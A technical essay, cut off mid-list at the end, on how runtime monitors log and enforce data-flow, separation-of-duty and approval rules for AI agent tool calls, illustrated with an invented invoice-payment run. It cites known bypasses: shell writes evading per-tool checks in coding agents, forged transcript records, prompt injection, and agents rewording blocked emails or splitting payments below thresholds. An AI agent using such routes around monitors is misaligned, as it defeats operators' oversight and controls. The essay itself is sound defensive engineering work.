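# Runtime logging and enforcement of data-flow and separation-of-duty policies for AI agent tool use

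## Tool calls, policies and the monitor between them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out, such as opening files, querying databases, sending emails and paying invoices. A tool call is a request by the agent to run a function outside the model. Organisations that deploy agents put rules on these calls, and some of the rules they care about most span several calls. For example, permission to send an email outside the company can depend on which file the agent opened ten minutes earlier, and permission to send a payment can depend on who created it. Runtime enforcement means checking each call against such rules before the call takes effect. The checking software needs a record of what has already happened, and that record is the source of much of the difficulty.

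Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, makes tool calls. The program around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a shell command that prints a file. The harness runs each requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model returns a final answer. One user message can lead to hundreds of calls.

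The model itself only produces text. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that controls belong in the software that runs the model's calls, because the model can affect the outside world only through that software. Tool output goes into the same prompt as the user's instructions, and models do not reliably tell the two apart, so a sentence planted in a web page or an invoice can influence the next call. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it is one reason AWS advises engineers to treat the model as untrusted.

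A rule written into the prompt ("never email customer data") works only if the agent follows it, and the agent is the component that isn't trusted. Microsoft's description of its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, current to April 2026, reports a policy violation rate of 26.67% when prompt instructions were the only safeguard. The exact figure deserves little weight, because it comes from an internal test of 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, and Microsoft offers an alternative to prompt-only safeguards.

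### Where a monitor can sit

Instead of relying on a rule in the prompt, a system can use a monitor, a component outside the model that compares each proposed action with the policy and either blocks the action or allows it to run. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) identifies at least six places for such a check between the model and the resource. Most designs put it in the harness, at a gateway in front of the tools, or in the operating system.

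A check in the harness has the most context, since it can use the tool's name, its arguments, the task and the earlier results. It is weaker once a tool starts running. *ActPlane* (2026) points out that harness-level checks observe only the requests that pass through the harness, so a subprocess or a compiled program can take an action that the check would have blocked in a tool call. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, found a version of this problem when they tested three deployed command-line coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The access checks were built into individual tools and did not cover the whole process, so a file write that the file tool refused succeeded through the shell.

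Gateways mostly serve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents discover and call tools on separate servers. Microsoft notes that MCP has no built-in point for evaluating a policy before a call runs, so engineers insert a proxy to do it. AWS's gateway blocks everything by default except what a policy specifically allows. Traffic that takes another route avoids these checks. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) addresses this by having the target systems reject any request to change something unless it carries the broker's own credentials.

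Operating-system controls apply to any process, whatever tool started it. *Permission Denied* (2026), which measures how coding agents cope with restricted environments, sends network traffic through a proxy that the agent cannot reconfigure, makes the file system read-only outside a small workspace, and runs the agent as an unprivileged user. Every child process inherits these limits, so the agent cannot escape them by launching a subprocess. But the operating system only has information about processes opening files or network connections. Surapani and colleagues observe that it can stop a command that wipes the disk but cannot determine whether the user's task authorises a particular email.

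Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off between context and authority. A check near the model has rich information about the task but is easy to bypass, and moving it nearer the resource makes it harder to bypass but leaves it with little information about why the resource is being requested. They recommend layering checks, which seems right for rules about payments and confidential files, because an action's meaning can be determined in the harness or at the gateway, while bypasses are easier to block closer to the resource.

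### Anderson's three demands

The standard for judging a monitor is older than any of this. In 1972 a panel working for the United States Air Force studied how people with different security clearances could share one computer when one of them might be hostile. Its report, by Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference that a program makes to data, to a device or to another program against a list of what its user may do. Anderson attached three demands to the mechanism that does the checking:

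1. It must always be invoked. If some programs may run without the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same demands.
2. It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter the check has no need to get past it.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and testing whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works in all cases.

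The report shows how the demands interact by applying them to a commercial system of the time, a Honeywell machine running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory. This memory check resembled a reference monitor, but it was not always invoked, because programs read and wrote files by calling the operating system, most of which ran with the check suspended. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not have met the demands either. It had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and penetration teams had already broken into it, so it was not tamper-proof.

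Security engineers now call constant invocation "complete mediation", meaning that every action the policy covers passes through the monitor before it takes effect. Li and colleagues apply Anderson's three requirements to agent defences and conclude that rules in the prompt meet none of them. Their conclusion is hard to dispute, because nothing forces the model to apply the rules, hostile text in the same prompt can override them, and nobody can test a large model's response to every possible input.

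Purpose-built monitors do better under certain conditions. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents a monitor that acts as the only MCP proxy between the model and the tool server. It runs in a separate process, which keeps the agent from modifying the policy, and it makes decisions using four layers of fixed rules that engineers can test one at a time. However, its complete mediation comes from the deployment rather than the code. The stated set-up has no other path to the tools, but giving the same agent a shell with network access may well create one.

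### What a check of single calls cannot express

Anderson's monitor checks one reference at a time against a table of users and resources. The table can change, but the check does not take earlier references into account. Many agent policies require more than this, however well the monitor is built.

Suppose a policy forbids sending anything from a confidential bank file to an outside address. A monitor that checks each call in isolation is a function *d* that takes only the call *c* as input and returns "allow" or "block". Let *c* be an email to a vendor that reads "We will pay you on Friday." On Monday the agent takes the date from a public payment calendar, and on Tuesday it takes the same date from the bank file. The policy permits Monday's email and forbids Tuesday's, but *c* is identical on both days, so *d*(*c*) is too. If *d* returns "allow", Tuesday's email leaks confidential information.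 If it returns "block", Monday's email is wrongly blocked, which is called a false denial: the monitor blocks an action that the policy would allow given the full facts. No choice of *d* can prevent both errors, because its input does not include the source of the date.

Workarounds either block legitimate work or miss some leaks. An administrator can forbid the agent to read the bank file, but then it cannot pay anyone. Forbidding outside email stops it from corresponding with vendors. A filter that scans outgoing text for account numbers will catch a verbatim copy but miss the mention of Friday.

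The remedy is to give the monitor a second input, the history *h*, which lists the events of the run so far in order. An event is anything that someone may record, such as a message, a call, a result, an approval or a handover to another agent. The decision becomes *d*(*h*, *c*). Even a very small summary of *h* can help. Let a bit *b* start at 0 and switch to 1 when the agent reads a confidential file, and let the monitor allow outside email only while *b* = 0. This check blocks Tuesday's email and allows Monday's. It also blocks a harmless note about office hours on any day when the agent has opened the bank file, so it is stricter than the rule it stands in for. Checks of this form suit safety properties, which are policies whose every violation happens at a definite point and cannot be repaired afterwards.

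*ActPlane* found that 95% of the policies it analysed that span several events depended on context, whereas 42% of the policies about content were self-contained. Widely available products still evaluate calls one by one. Cedar, the policy language in AWS's gateway, excludes stateful operations, so identical requests always receive the same decision, whatever the state of the system. AWS presents this as a virtue, and it does make policies fast to evaluate and open to mathematical analysis, but it also makes *d*(*c*) above fail. An engineer could presumably compute the bit *b* in another component and pass it to Cedar as an attribute of the request, but the guarantee would then depend on that component keeping *b* correct.

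### An audit log and a monitor's state

A log is the stored record of a history, possibly with events or fields missing. A system can keep a log without checking it before the next action. Microsoft's toolkit, for example, records every attempted call, decision and outcome, but does not yet correlate sequences of individually allowed calls. It would therefore allow the last call of a forbidden sequence even though the earlier calls were in the log.

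Audit is a separate job that is useful in its own right. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, calls it security surveillance and says it should detect breaches and attempted break-ins and assess the damage. He wanted the level of detail to be adjustable, for instance to record every transaction of one suspect user while keeping a running record of a few communication links, because each measurement is of interest only some of the time. *Agent-Warden* (2026), a recent system with a similar purpose, uses the Linux kernel to record which processes an agent starts and which files they touch. Its stated goal is to observe. Surapani and colleagues point out that logging after execution supports an audit but cannot prevent an irreversible side effect.

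The state that a monitor consults has different requirements from an audit log. An audit entry can arrive a minute late without harm, but if the agent sends its email before the read of the bank file has updated *b*, the monitor decides on *b* = 0 and releases the message. Investigators also want as much detail as they can store, while the crude rule above needs only one bit of state. A missing entry in an audit log may leave an investigator without an answer, but the same omission in the monitor's state lets a forbidden action through or blocks a legitimate one. A system can keep both kinds of record, as the monitor in *Causality Laundering* does. It maintains a graph of where data came from, which it uses in its decisions, and an audit log in which each entry is cryptographically chained to the one before.

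The model's own context is a poor substitute for either. Bolin explains that Codex replaces a conversation with a shorter version once it passes a size limit, so events drop out of the context. Li and colleagues found that all three agents they tested would load a forged transcript record as a genuine user message when resuming a session.

### The invoice run

The invoice run, an invented example, illustrates several of these difficulties in eight steps. Three terms help in reading it. A principal is a person, agent or service in whose name an action happens. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) likewise counts users, orchestrating agents, delegated agents and services among the principals of a workflow. A label is a mark on data that shows how secret or trustworthy it is, such as "confidential" or "untrusted". A session is the period of activity whose history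 a rule may use.

1. Dana, a clerk, asks an agent named Prep to pay invoice 17.
2. Prep reads the invoice, which came by email from outside the company.
3. Prep reads the confidential vendor bank file.
4. Prep creates payment P17 for $12,000.
5. Prep hands P17 to a second agent, Check.
6. Check proposes to approve P17, using an access token issued to Dana.
7. Prep proposes an email telling the vendor the payment date.
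8. Prep proposes to release P17, now for $12,900.

Dana, Prep and Check are all principals. The invoice is labelled "untrusted" and the bank file is labelled "confidential". Whoever deploys the agents decides where the session ends. If the handover in step 5 opens a new session, a rule limited to that new session cannot use information about who requested or created the payment.

The company has three rules.

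- FLOW: nothing derived from the bank file goes to an outside address.
- DUTY: the person behind a payment's creation may not be behind its approval.
- APPROVAL: nobody may release a payment above $10,000 without an approval of that payment in that amount.

Steps 6, 7 and 8 are candidate actions, and an accounts department makes calls like these every day. To judge step 6, a monitor has to trace two agents and a token back to the people behind them. For the email in step 7, it has to establish whether the payment date came from the file that Prep read in step 3. For step 8, it has to compare the amount in the release call with the amount in the approval that a different agent proposed in step 6.

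## Which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a run

A monitor that takes the history *h* as a second input can enforce many rules that no check of single calls can. But no monitor can enforce every policy, not even an ideal one that receives every event of a run, in full and in order. The monitors below are all ideal, and one with less memory or a partial view can enforce less.

A policy here is a set *P* of permitted histories, and a run complies if its history belongs to *P*. For example, APPROVAL is the set of histories in which every release of a payment above $10,000 comes after a matching approval. Histories may be infinite because an agent that handles invoices all year has no planned last step.

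### Schneider's theorem

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor that can only stop the run can enforce safety properties and nothing else. Such a monitor receives each step just before it happens and ends the run if the step would break the policy. A set *P* of histories is a safety property if every history outside *P* has a finite beginning with no continuation in *P*.

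The proof relies on two limits of the monitor. It observes a single run, so the policy has to classify each history on its own, without reference to what the agent might have done in other runs. It also has a record only of past events. Suppose a company lets an urgent payment go out first, provided that somebody approves it afterwards. A history that ends with the release breaks this rule, but the same history followed by an approval complies. At the moment of release, the monitor cannot determine whether an approval will follow. If it allows the payment, the run may end in violation, and if it stops the run, it may block one that would have complied. So for any policy that this monitor enforces exactly, once a history violates the policy, every continuation of that history must violate it too.

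Finally, the monitor cannot undo a step, so it has to intervene after finitely many events. It cannot enforce a policy whose violations show up only over an infinite run, because there is never a point at which to intervene.

Stopping additional runs never breaks a safety property, so a monitor for a strict rule also enforces any looser rule that the strict one implies, though it falsely denies some actions that the looser rule allows. Engineers can also enforce several rules at once by running a monitor for each, such as one for DUTY and one for APPROVAL, side by side.

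Schneider also considered monitors that can refuse a single step instead of ending the run, as an agent's monitor usually does when it blocks one call and lets the agent try something else. Having this choice does not change the set of policies a monitor can enforce.

### A security automaton for the bank file

Schneider also described the security automaton, a machine that recognises safety properties. It has a set of states, one or more initial states, a set of input symbols (here, events) and a transition function, which gives the possible next states for each state and event. If the function gives no next state, the automaton rejects the event. To use the automaton as a monitor, an engineer runs it alongside the agent, feeds it each event before the event takes effect, and blocks any event it rejects.

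One of Schneider's examples forbids sending a message after reading a file. With slightly different labels it becomes the rule "no outside email after a confidential read":

```
              confidential read
start --> CLEAN ----------------> EXPOSED

CLEAN:    every other event leaves the state as it is
EXPOSED:  every event except an outside email leaves the state as it is
          an outside email has no transition, so the monitor blocks it
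```

These two states are the two values of the bit *b* that stood in for FLOW earlier. If the monitor refuses a bad call and lets the run continue, the automaton goes through the following steps in the invoice run.

| Step | Event | State before | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Dana asks Prep to pay invoice 17 | CLEAN | stays CLEAN |
| 2 | Prep reads the invoice | CLEAN | stays CLEAN |
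| 3 | Prep reads the bank file | CLEAN | moves to EXPOSED |
| 4 | Prep creates P17 | EXPOSED | stays EXPOSED |
| 5 | Prep hands P17 to Check | EXPOSED | stays EXPOSED |
| 6 | Check proposes to approve P17 | EXPOSED | stays EXPOSED |
| 7 | Prep proposes the email to the vendor | EXPOSED | no transition: blocked |
| 8 | Prep proposes to release P17 | EXPOSED | stays EXPOSED |

The automaton allows steps 6 and 8 because it covers only email. DUTY and APPROVAL need separate automata with more than two states. For DUTY, the state could be a table that records the person behind each payment an agent creates. Schneider's definition allows this because an automaton may have infinitely many states, and a designer may describe them with variables instead of drawing them. Real computers have finite memory, but Schneider expected practical policies to need only a modest amount.

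The state can also be a count. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a monitor that scores each request partly by the agent's recent behaviour, and classifies the rules it enforces as safety properties in Schneider's sense. Fernandez tested the monitor on 500 financial transfer requests, each valid in isolation. An engine with the same scoring formula but no memory approved all 500. The version with memory let two go through autonomously, began escalating requests after three actions and refused them after 11. Fernandez designed the workload to expose this gap, so the figures illustrate what memory makes possible but don't measure how often real agents misbehave in this way.

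### Holding actions back and inserting new ones

A monitor that blocks everything lets no violation through, and is useless. To rule it out, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, judge monitors by two requirements:

- Soundness: whatever leaves the monitor and becomes observable to the outside world obeys the policy.
- Transparency: if a run already obeys the policy, the monitor preserves its meaning.

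A false denial is a failure of transparency. Whether a monitor is sound and transparent depends on the policy. The two-state automaton is sound and transparent for "no outside email after a confidential read", but it is not transparent for FLOW because it blocks the harmless note about office hours.

Ligatti and colleagues then defined a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress an action, so that the outside world never observes it, and insert actions that the program did not request. It can use both abilities to postpone a decision. The monitor suppresses a doubtful action but lets the program continue as if the action had gone through, keeps a copy, and inserts the copy later if the sequence turns out to be legal.

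*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) gives the example of a market where customers must take apples and pay for them, in either order. If a customer pays first, the monitor holds the payment until the customer takes the matching apples, then releases both actions together. The same technique works for the urgent payment that needs approval afterwards. The monitor holds the payment until the approval arrives. If no approval comes, the payment never leaves the company, so nobody outside observes a violation.

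In theory, if every run ends, an edit automaton can enforce any policy that judges each history on its own, as long as a computer can decide whether a given history complies. The automaton holds back every action until the history so far complies, then releases the held actions.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that, for runs that may go on forever, a monitor can enforce what they call renewal properties, provided that compliance is decidable and an empty run complies. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when its history so far complies at infinitely many points. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some non-safety properties, such as "a run that does anything at all must eventually perform an audit".

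The gain is smaller for agents than this suggests. The 2003 work also considered a stricter standard, under which the monitor must forward each action of a compliant run before the program produces the next. Under this standard, if the program may attempt any sequence of actions, the monitor can enforce only safety properties, even if it can suppress and insert actions. Ligatti and colleagues recommend the stricter standard for interactive programs that need the result of one action before they continue. Tool-using agents are such programs. A monitor can hold back an agent's call only if it can return something truthful enough in the meantime, such as "payment queued".

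Files are a favourable case because a change to a file can wait without anyone outside noticing. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for command-line agents that runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system, observes which files the command reads and writes, and intercepts outgoing network requests. The monitor suppresses these file changes and requests until it has checked them against the policy. If the policy permits them, it inserts them by keeping the changes and forwarding the requests, and otherwise it discards them.

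A monitor cannot hold back an email to a vendor in the same way if the agent needs the reply. Ligatti and colleagues use this case to show the limit of their theory, since a monitor cannot simulate sending a message, receive a real reply, and then cancel the message. Monitors are also limited in which actions they can insert. For example, a monitor cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it doesn't have.

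### Events that a monitor can only observe

Schneider proved that every policy a monitor can enforce by stopping a run is a safety property. However, such a monitor cannot enforce every safety property. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, explains why by distinguishing controllable events, which the monitor can prevent, from only-observable events, which it can record but not prevent.

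An agent's tool calls are controllable under complete mediation. Several other events in its history are not:

- A tool result is only observable, because the tool has already run when the result arrives. The monitor may still be able to keep the result from the model, but delivery to the model is a separate event.
- A clock tick is only observable, since nobody can stop time.
- The act of an outsider is only observable if it does not pass through the monitor. The vendor may change its bank account, or an administrator may give Dana a new role in the personnel system.

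The agent's monitor cannot enforce the rule "while a payment is open, the person behind it may not hold the approver role". The rule is a safety property, because once Dana has held the role while P17 is open, nothing later can undo the violation. But the violation occurs when the administrator assigns the role, which the monitor can detect but not prevent. Stopping Prep and Check after the assignment would be too late, and stopping them earlier would halt a run that had complied so far.

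A monitor can enforce the rule if it is reworded as "nobody who is behind a payment may approve it, whatever roles they hold". Any violation then ends with an approval, which the monitor can block. The monitor still uses what it has observed about people and roles.

Basin and colleagues turned this into an exact condition. A monitor that observes all events and can stop the controllable ones can enforce a policy if and only if three things hold:

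1. Every violation has a finite beginning that ends in a controllable event and that no continuation can repair.
2. A computer can decide whether a finite history is the beginning of some permitted one.
3. The empty history complies.

An engineer can often check the first condition by eye when the rule is written as a small automaton. If the automaton can reach a state that has no transition for an event the monitor can observe but not block, the rule is not enforceable as it stands. The two-state automaton passes because its only missing transition is for an outside email, which the monitor can block. Software can run the check for any policy written as a finite automaton, although the computation required can grow steeply with the automaton's size. For policies that need a stack of unlimited depth, Basin and colleagues proved that no program can decide in every case whether the policy is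 enforceable.

One of their examples is close to a rule that an operator might well write for an agent: after a failure, the system must undo its completed actions in reverse order before it continues. A monitor can enforce this rule if it can prevent failures. If it can only observe them, it cannot enforce the rule, because a second failure may occur during the undoing, which the rule does not allow.

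### Eventual reviews and deadlines

No finite history can permanently violate the rule "every payment is eventually reviewed", because however long P17 has waited, a review may still come. The rule is a liveness property, meaning that every finite history has some continuation that complies. A stopping monitor therefore never reaches a point where it should stop the run. It could forbid every action except submitting P17 for review. That restriction is a safety property, but the agent could comply by doing nothing. Schneider makes the same point about a seller whose customer has paid. A security automaton can block every action except delivery, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

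Even an edit automaton has trouble enforcing a rule that every payment must eventually be reviewed. Ligatti and colleagues discuss the equivalent rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens, and their counterexample also applies to payments. Suppose the agents create payments 1 and 2, somebody reviews payment 1, the agents create payment 3, somebody reviews payment 2, and so on without end. Every payment is eventually reviewed, but from the first event on, at least one payment is always waiting for review. A monitor that releases actions only in their original order, and only when the history so far complies, would therefore hold back the entire run forever.

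The difficulty should disappear if the order of events between different payments does not matter, because the monitor could then release each payment together with its review, as it did with the apples. In practice, this is a simpler rule, "no payment takes effect before its review", which a monitor can enforce just by blocking unreviewed payments. The reviewer must be able to inspect the pending payment, so the company needs a way to store a payment without sending it. If the business can accept the delay, this rule seems better than the original because it doesn't depend on someone doing the review later.

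A policy with a deadline, such as "Every payment is reviewed within 24 hours of its creation", is a safety property, because once 24 hours have passed without a review, no later event can repair the violation. But a clock tick completes the violation, and a monitor cannot block a clock tick. Basin and colleagues analyze a similar rule, which requires a delivery within three time units of each request. The monitor has to allow the request and the next three ticks, because the delivery may still arrive in time. The fourth tick then breaks the rule. Blocking the original request would have prevented the violation, but it would also have blocked every run in which the delivery came on time.

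A policy can still be enforceable if it depends on a clock that the monitor can only observe. Another of their rules forbids a login for three time units after a failed attempt. A monitor can enforce it by counting ticks and blocking logins until enough have passed, because only a login would violate the rule, and logins are controllable.

To enforce the 24-hour rule, the monitor must be able to make a review happen in time, which is a form of insertion. If an automatic check counts as a review, the monitor can start one in the 23rd hour. If the rule requires a manager's judgement, the monitor can send a reminder, but it cannot insert the judgement. The company may then prefer a rule that the monitor can enforce itself, such as "cancel any payment that has had no review after 23 hours", if the monitor has the credentials to cancel payments and can act on time.

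The rule can also set its deadline in steps instead of hours, as Schneider suggests for a similar rule about access to resources. If the review must happen before the agent makes ten more tool calls, the tenth call without a review completes the violation, and the monitor can block it. But the monitor can also satisfy this rule by halting the agent, which may leave P17 unreviewed for months.

### Policies that compare several runs

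All of these policies can be checked against one history at a time. FLOW, taken literally, requires comparing histories, because a single history may not show whether the payment date in Prep's email depended on the bank file. Prep might have written "Friday" whatever the file contained. Testing this would require changing the file, keeping everything else the same, running the agents again and comparing the emails.

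Goguen and Meseguer made this comparison into a definition in 1982. Their condition, noninterference, requires that what one group of users does has no effect on what another group can observe. For the invoice run, let *S* be the set of all histories that the agents could produce. A simple version for the contents of the bank file then reads:

for all *h* and *h*′ in *S*: if *h* and *h*′ have the same non-confidential inputs, the vendor observes the same thing in both.

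This version assumes that agents always respond to the same inputs in the same way. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so for a real agent one would have to compare the whole range of emails it might send given one file with the range it might send given another.

The condition refers to pairs of histories, so no set of individually permitted histories can express it. Clarkson and Schneider later called this broader class of policies hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of histories, so whether a system satisfies it depends on the whole set of histories the system could produce. Schneider had already shown in 2000 that a monitor of single runs cannot enforce an information-flow policy exactly, because whether information flows in one run depends partly on what would have happened in other runs, which the monitor never observes.

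Blocking more runs never breaks a safety property, but Schneider points out that it can break an information-flow policy, because the runs that remain may reveal more than the full set did. The two-state automaton can cause this problem. Suppose the company also wants to hide whether Prep opened the bank file, and Prep would always email the vendor if the monitor didn't intervene. With the monitor, the email arrives only if Prep has not opened the file, so a vendor who gets no email can infer that Prep opened it.

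Monitors therefore enforce a rule about a single run instead of noninterference. Taint tracking labels confidential data and copies the label to anything that may have been derived from it. This can block too much. For example, Sistla and colleagues treat a file as tainted if a script wrote it after reading a confidential file, even if the script copied nothing from the confidential file.

A monitor can also block too little. Suppose Prep sends the vendor one of two public form letters, depending on what the confidential bank file says. A tracker that follows only copied text would allow either letter, since neither contains confidential text. But a vendor who knows how Prep chooses can infer something about the file from which letter arrives.

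## What the record of a tool call must contain

The monitors in the previous section received every event in full, but a real monitor works from records that hold only the fields an engineer chose to store. APPROVAL is enforceable in theory, but a monitor cannot enforce it if its records leave out payment amounts.

The record below describes step 6 of the invoice run, in which Check proposes to approve P17. The layout is invented, but rules about tool calls commonly need these fields.

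```
event:         6, after event 5
time:          10:42:07
session:       invoice-17
kind:          tool call
agent:         Check
on behalf of:  Dana, through Prep
tool:          approve_payment, version 3
arguments:     payment P17, amount $12,000
resource:      payment P17, labelled confidential and untrusted
links:         event 4 (creation of P17), event 5 (handover from Prep)
verdict:       blocked under DUTY, policy version 8
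approval:      none needed for this call
result:        none, because the call did not run
```

### What each field is for

The event number identifies the event and gives its place in the history. Clock times alone are unreliable for ordering events when agents run on different machines. If Check's clock is two seconds slow, its approval of a payment may carry an earlier time than the payment's creation. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a minimal record in which the time is only a local claim and each record refers to the one before it. Even an unbroken sequence of these references does not prove that nothing else happened in parallel.

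The monitor can use the session field to select the events that a rule may use. A limit of $50,000 per vendor per day needs a session that lasts at least a day. If every invoice opens a new session, the monitor starts counting from zero each time.

The record must name both the agent that made the call and the person or service it acts for. If the records name only agents, P17 appears to satisfy DUTY because Prep created it and Check approved it, though both act for Dana. If the record of step 6 names only Dana, because the token was hers, an investigator cannot tell whether she approved the payment herself or an agent used her token. The delegation chain, which runs from Dana to Prep to Check, connects the agent to the person. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draft by Booth, Fisher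 and colleagues (2026), addresses this problem. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the proposed project would examine logs that trace an action to the agent's identity and then to the human who delegated the permission.

The tool's name and version identify the code that would run. If a messaging tool could reach only colleagues in version 2 but accepts outside addresses in version 3, a rule that treats the tool as internal would miss messages sent outside. The arguments give details such as the amount and the recipient.

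The resource is whatever the call reads or changes. Its label is usually not among the arguments. In step 3 the argument may be just a file name, so the monitor has to look up the file's "confidential" label. The record should keep the label the file had when the agent read it, because an administrator may change the label later. If a search tool can return any document in the company, the monitor cannot determine the label until the result arrives.

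The result can contain facts that did not exist when the agent made the call. In step 4, Prep supplies a vendor and an amount, and the payment system returns the number P17. Without that result, the monitor cannot connect the creation of P17 to its approval. The monitor must therefore fill in each record in stages, storing the proposed call first, then the verdict, then the result if the tool runs. A candidate action has no result yet, so a rule can use results only from earlier calls.

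Links connect an event to earlier ones. Some are exact, such as the link between a result and its call. Others are dependencies, which record that one event may have influenced another. FLOW requires a dependency between the bank file and the email in step 7. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes influence from support, because a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it. FLOW concerns influence, because the contents of the bank file leak if they shape the email, whether or not they justified writing it.

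The verdict shows whether the monitor released the call, and the policy version shows which rules the monitor applied. Suppose the company lowers the threshold in APPROVAL from $20,000 to $10,000 on Wednesday. An unapproved release of $12,000 on Tuesday complied with the policy in force, but an auditor who checked it against the new version would call it a violation.

The approval reference identifies the approval that a call relies on. Without it, the monitor has to search for an approval that seems to fit, and might accept the same approval for two payments.

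### Blocked calls, retries and handovers

A log of only completed calls leaves out events, such as blocked attempts and approvals, that affect how a monitor or an auditor should judge the completed calls. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. A policy check had blocked the agent's earlier attempt to send a different email, so the agent changed the text, and a person approved the second attempt. If the log holds only the read and the final email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent was following the policy or working around it.

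A monitor can also use records of blocked calls. Suppose it refuses to release P17 for $12,900, and Prep then creates two payments of $6,450 to the same vendor. Both are below the $10,000 threshold and look ordinary in a log of only completed calls. If the log also includes the refused release, a rule can require a person to review any further payment to that vendor.

Rejected approvals matter for a similar reason, since an agent could ask one manager after another until somebody agrees. Brömme lists them among the events that a system must always capture, and lists repeated failed calls among those it captures according to risk.

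Failed calls and retries also affect running totals. Suppose Prep releases a payment of $9,000, the connection times out, and Prep tries again successfully. The bank may have carried out both requests, in which case $18,000 has left the company, but a log with only the successful call gives a total of $9,000. The log should contain both attempts, a link between them, and an "unknown" result for the one that timed out. The monitor can then count $18,000 until the bank confirms what happened.

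A handover can pass on a task, data and authority at once. When Prep hands P17 to Check in step 5, Check receives information derived from the bank file and acts under Dana's instruction. If the monitor has no record of the handover and keeps a separate state for each agent, Check starts in the CLEAN state and may email outsiders. Check's actions also can't be traced back to Dana. Nian and colleagues describe the same failure in a case where one agent delegates a task to another, which then calls an outside service through a third-party add-on. The log records the agent that made the call but not the one that initiated the task. They report that current traces rarely represent retries, approvals and handovers as identifiable phases of a run.

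### Which rules need which fields

The table below lists the information the monitor needs about the candidate action separately from the information it needs about earlier events. The table assumes that each record has an event number and that the monitor can distinguish completed calls from blocked ones.

| Kind of rule | Example | Fields of the candidate action | Fields of earlier events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
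| Single call | No payment to an account outside the approved list | Tool and version, arguments | None |
| Ordering | No payment before the agent has read the invoice | Session, tool, arguments | Session, order, tool, resource, result |
| Running total | At most $50,000 per vendor per day | Time, session, tool, vendor, amount | Time, session, tool, vendor, amount, result, links between retries |
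| Data flow | FLOW | Tool, recipient, links to the data used | Resource, label, links, handovers |
| Separation of duty | DUTY | Tool, payment, agent, person, delegation chain | The same fields for the payment's creation, and its result |
| Approval | APPROVAL | Tool, payment, amount, approval reference | The approval's identifier, payment, amount, approver and decision |

An auditor needs the policy version to check past decisions. The table omits it because the monitor applies the current policy to the candidate action.

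The table also omits the model's stated reasons. Check might explain step 6 by saying that Dana asked for the approval or that the amounts match, but DUTY forbids the approval either way because Dana is behind the payment's creation. Nian and colleagues likewise define the unit of an audit as the policy-relevant action, such as a tool call, an approval or a delegation, rather than every internal state of the model. Stated reasons are also poor evidence because a prompt injection could lead the agent to write "the manager has already approved this".

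The model's reasoning must be recorded if the agent sends it somewhere. If Prep includes its reasoning in the handover to Check, the text may contain details from the bank file, so the monitor should label it like any other message. Investigators may also want an agent's stated reasons as clues to why it misbehaved.

Some rules depend on meaning and cannot be checked from structured fields alone. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer. To apply it, a person or an automated system must judge the outgoing message, but does not need the agent's explanation of why it wrote the message.

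### When a missing field makes a rule undecidable

Nian and colleagues ask what an auditor needs for a defensible verdict on an agent's action. They write the verdict as five items: the action, its context, whether it complied, who was responsible, and what protects the record from alteration. Each item corresponds to a dimension of what they call auditability:

- Action recoverability: the log covers the relevant actions in enough detail to reconstruct them.
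- Lifecycle coverage: the log covers the phases of the run, including retries, approvals and handovers.
- Policy checkability: the log has enough information for a program to determine whether the run complied.
- Responsibility attribution: the log connects each action to the agents and people behind it.
- Evidence integrity: an auditor has grounds for trusting that nobody has altered the log, for instance because cryptography links the entries.

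They define measures for each dimension, some of which reveal problems that a count of logged events would miss. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the average share of required fields present in the record of each logged action. A log that stores only the tool's name for every call has an action coverage of 100% and a record fidelity close to zero.

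Their measure of responsibility compares the chain in the log with the true one, starting from the agent that made the call. For step 6, the true chain is Check, Prep, Dana. A log that names only Check scores one out of three. A log that names Check and Dana but omits Prep gets the same score because the measure stops at the first gap, even though the log names the person needed to check DUTY. A company enforcing a specific rule should therefore check that the log contains the fields the rule needs, rather than rely on the general score.

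When an auditor checks a rule against a log, the framework allows three outcomes: comply, violate and undecidable. Undecidable means that the log lacks the information to show whether the rule was followed. Under Proposition 1 of *Auditable Agents*, a rule is undecidable from the log if at least one field it requires is missing from the record of every step that could help to decide it, provided there is at least one such step.

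A rule is decidable only if the records of the steps in *S*, taken together, contain every field in *F*. If a field in *F* is missing from all of these records, the outcome can be neither "comply" nor "violate".

For DUTY, *F* includes the person behind an action, and *S* includes the creation of P17, the handover and the approval. Suppose the log names the agents but leaves out every person, including the owner of the token in step 6. It then contains these facts:

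- Prep created P17.
- Prep handed P17 to Check.
- Check proposed to approve P17.

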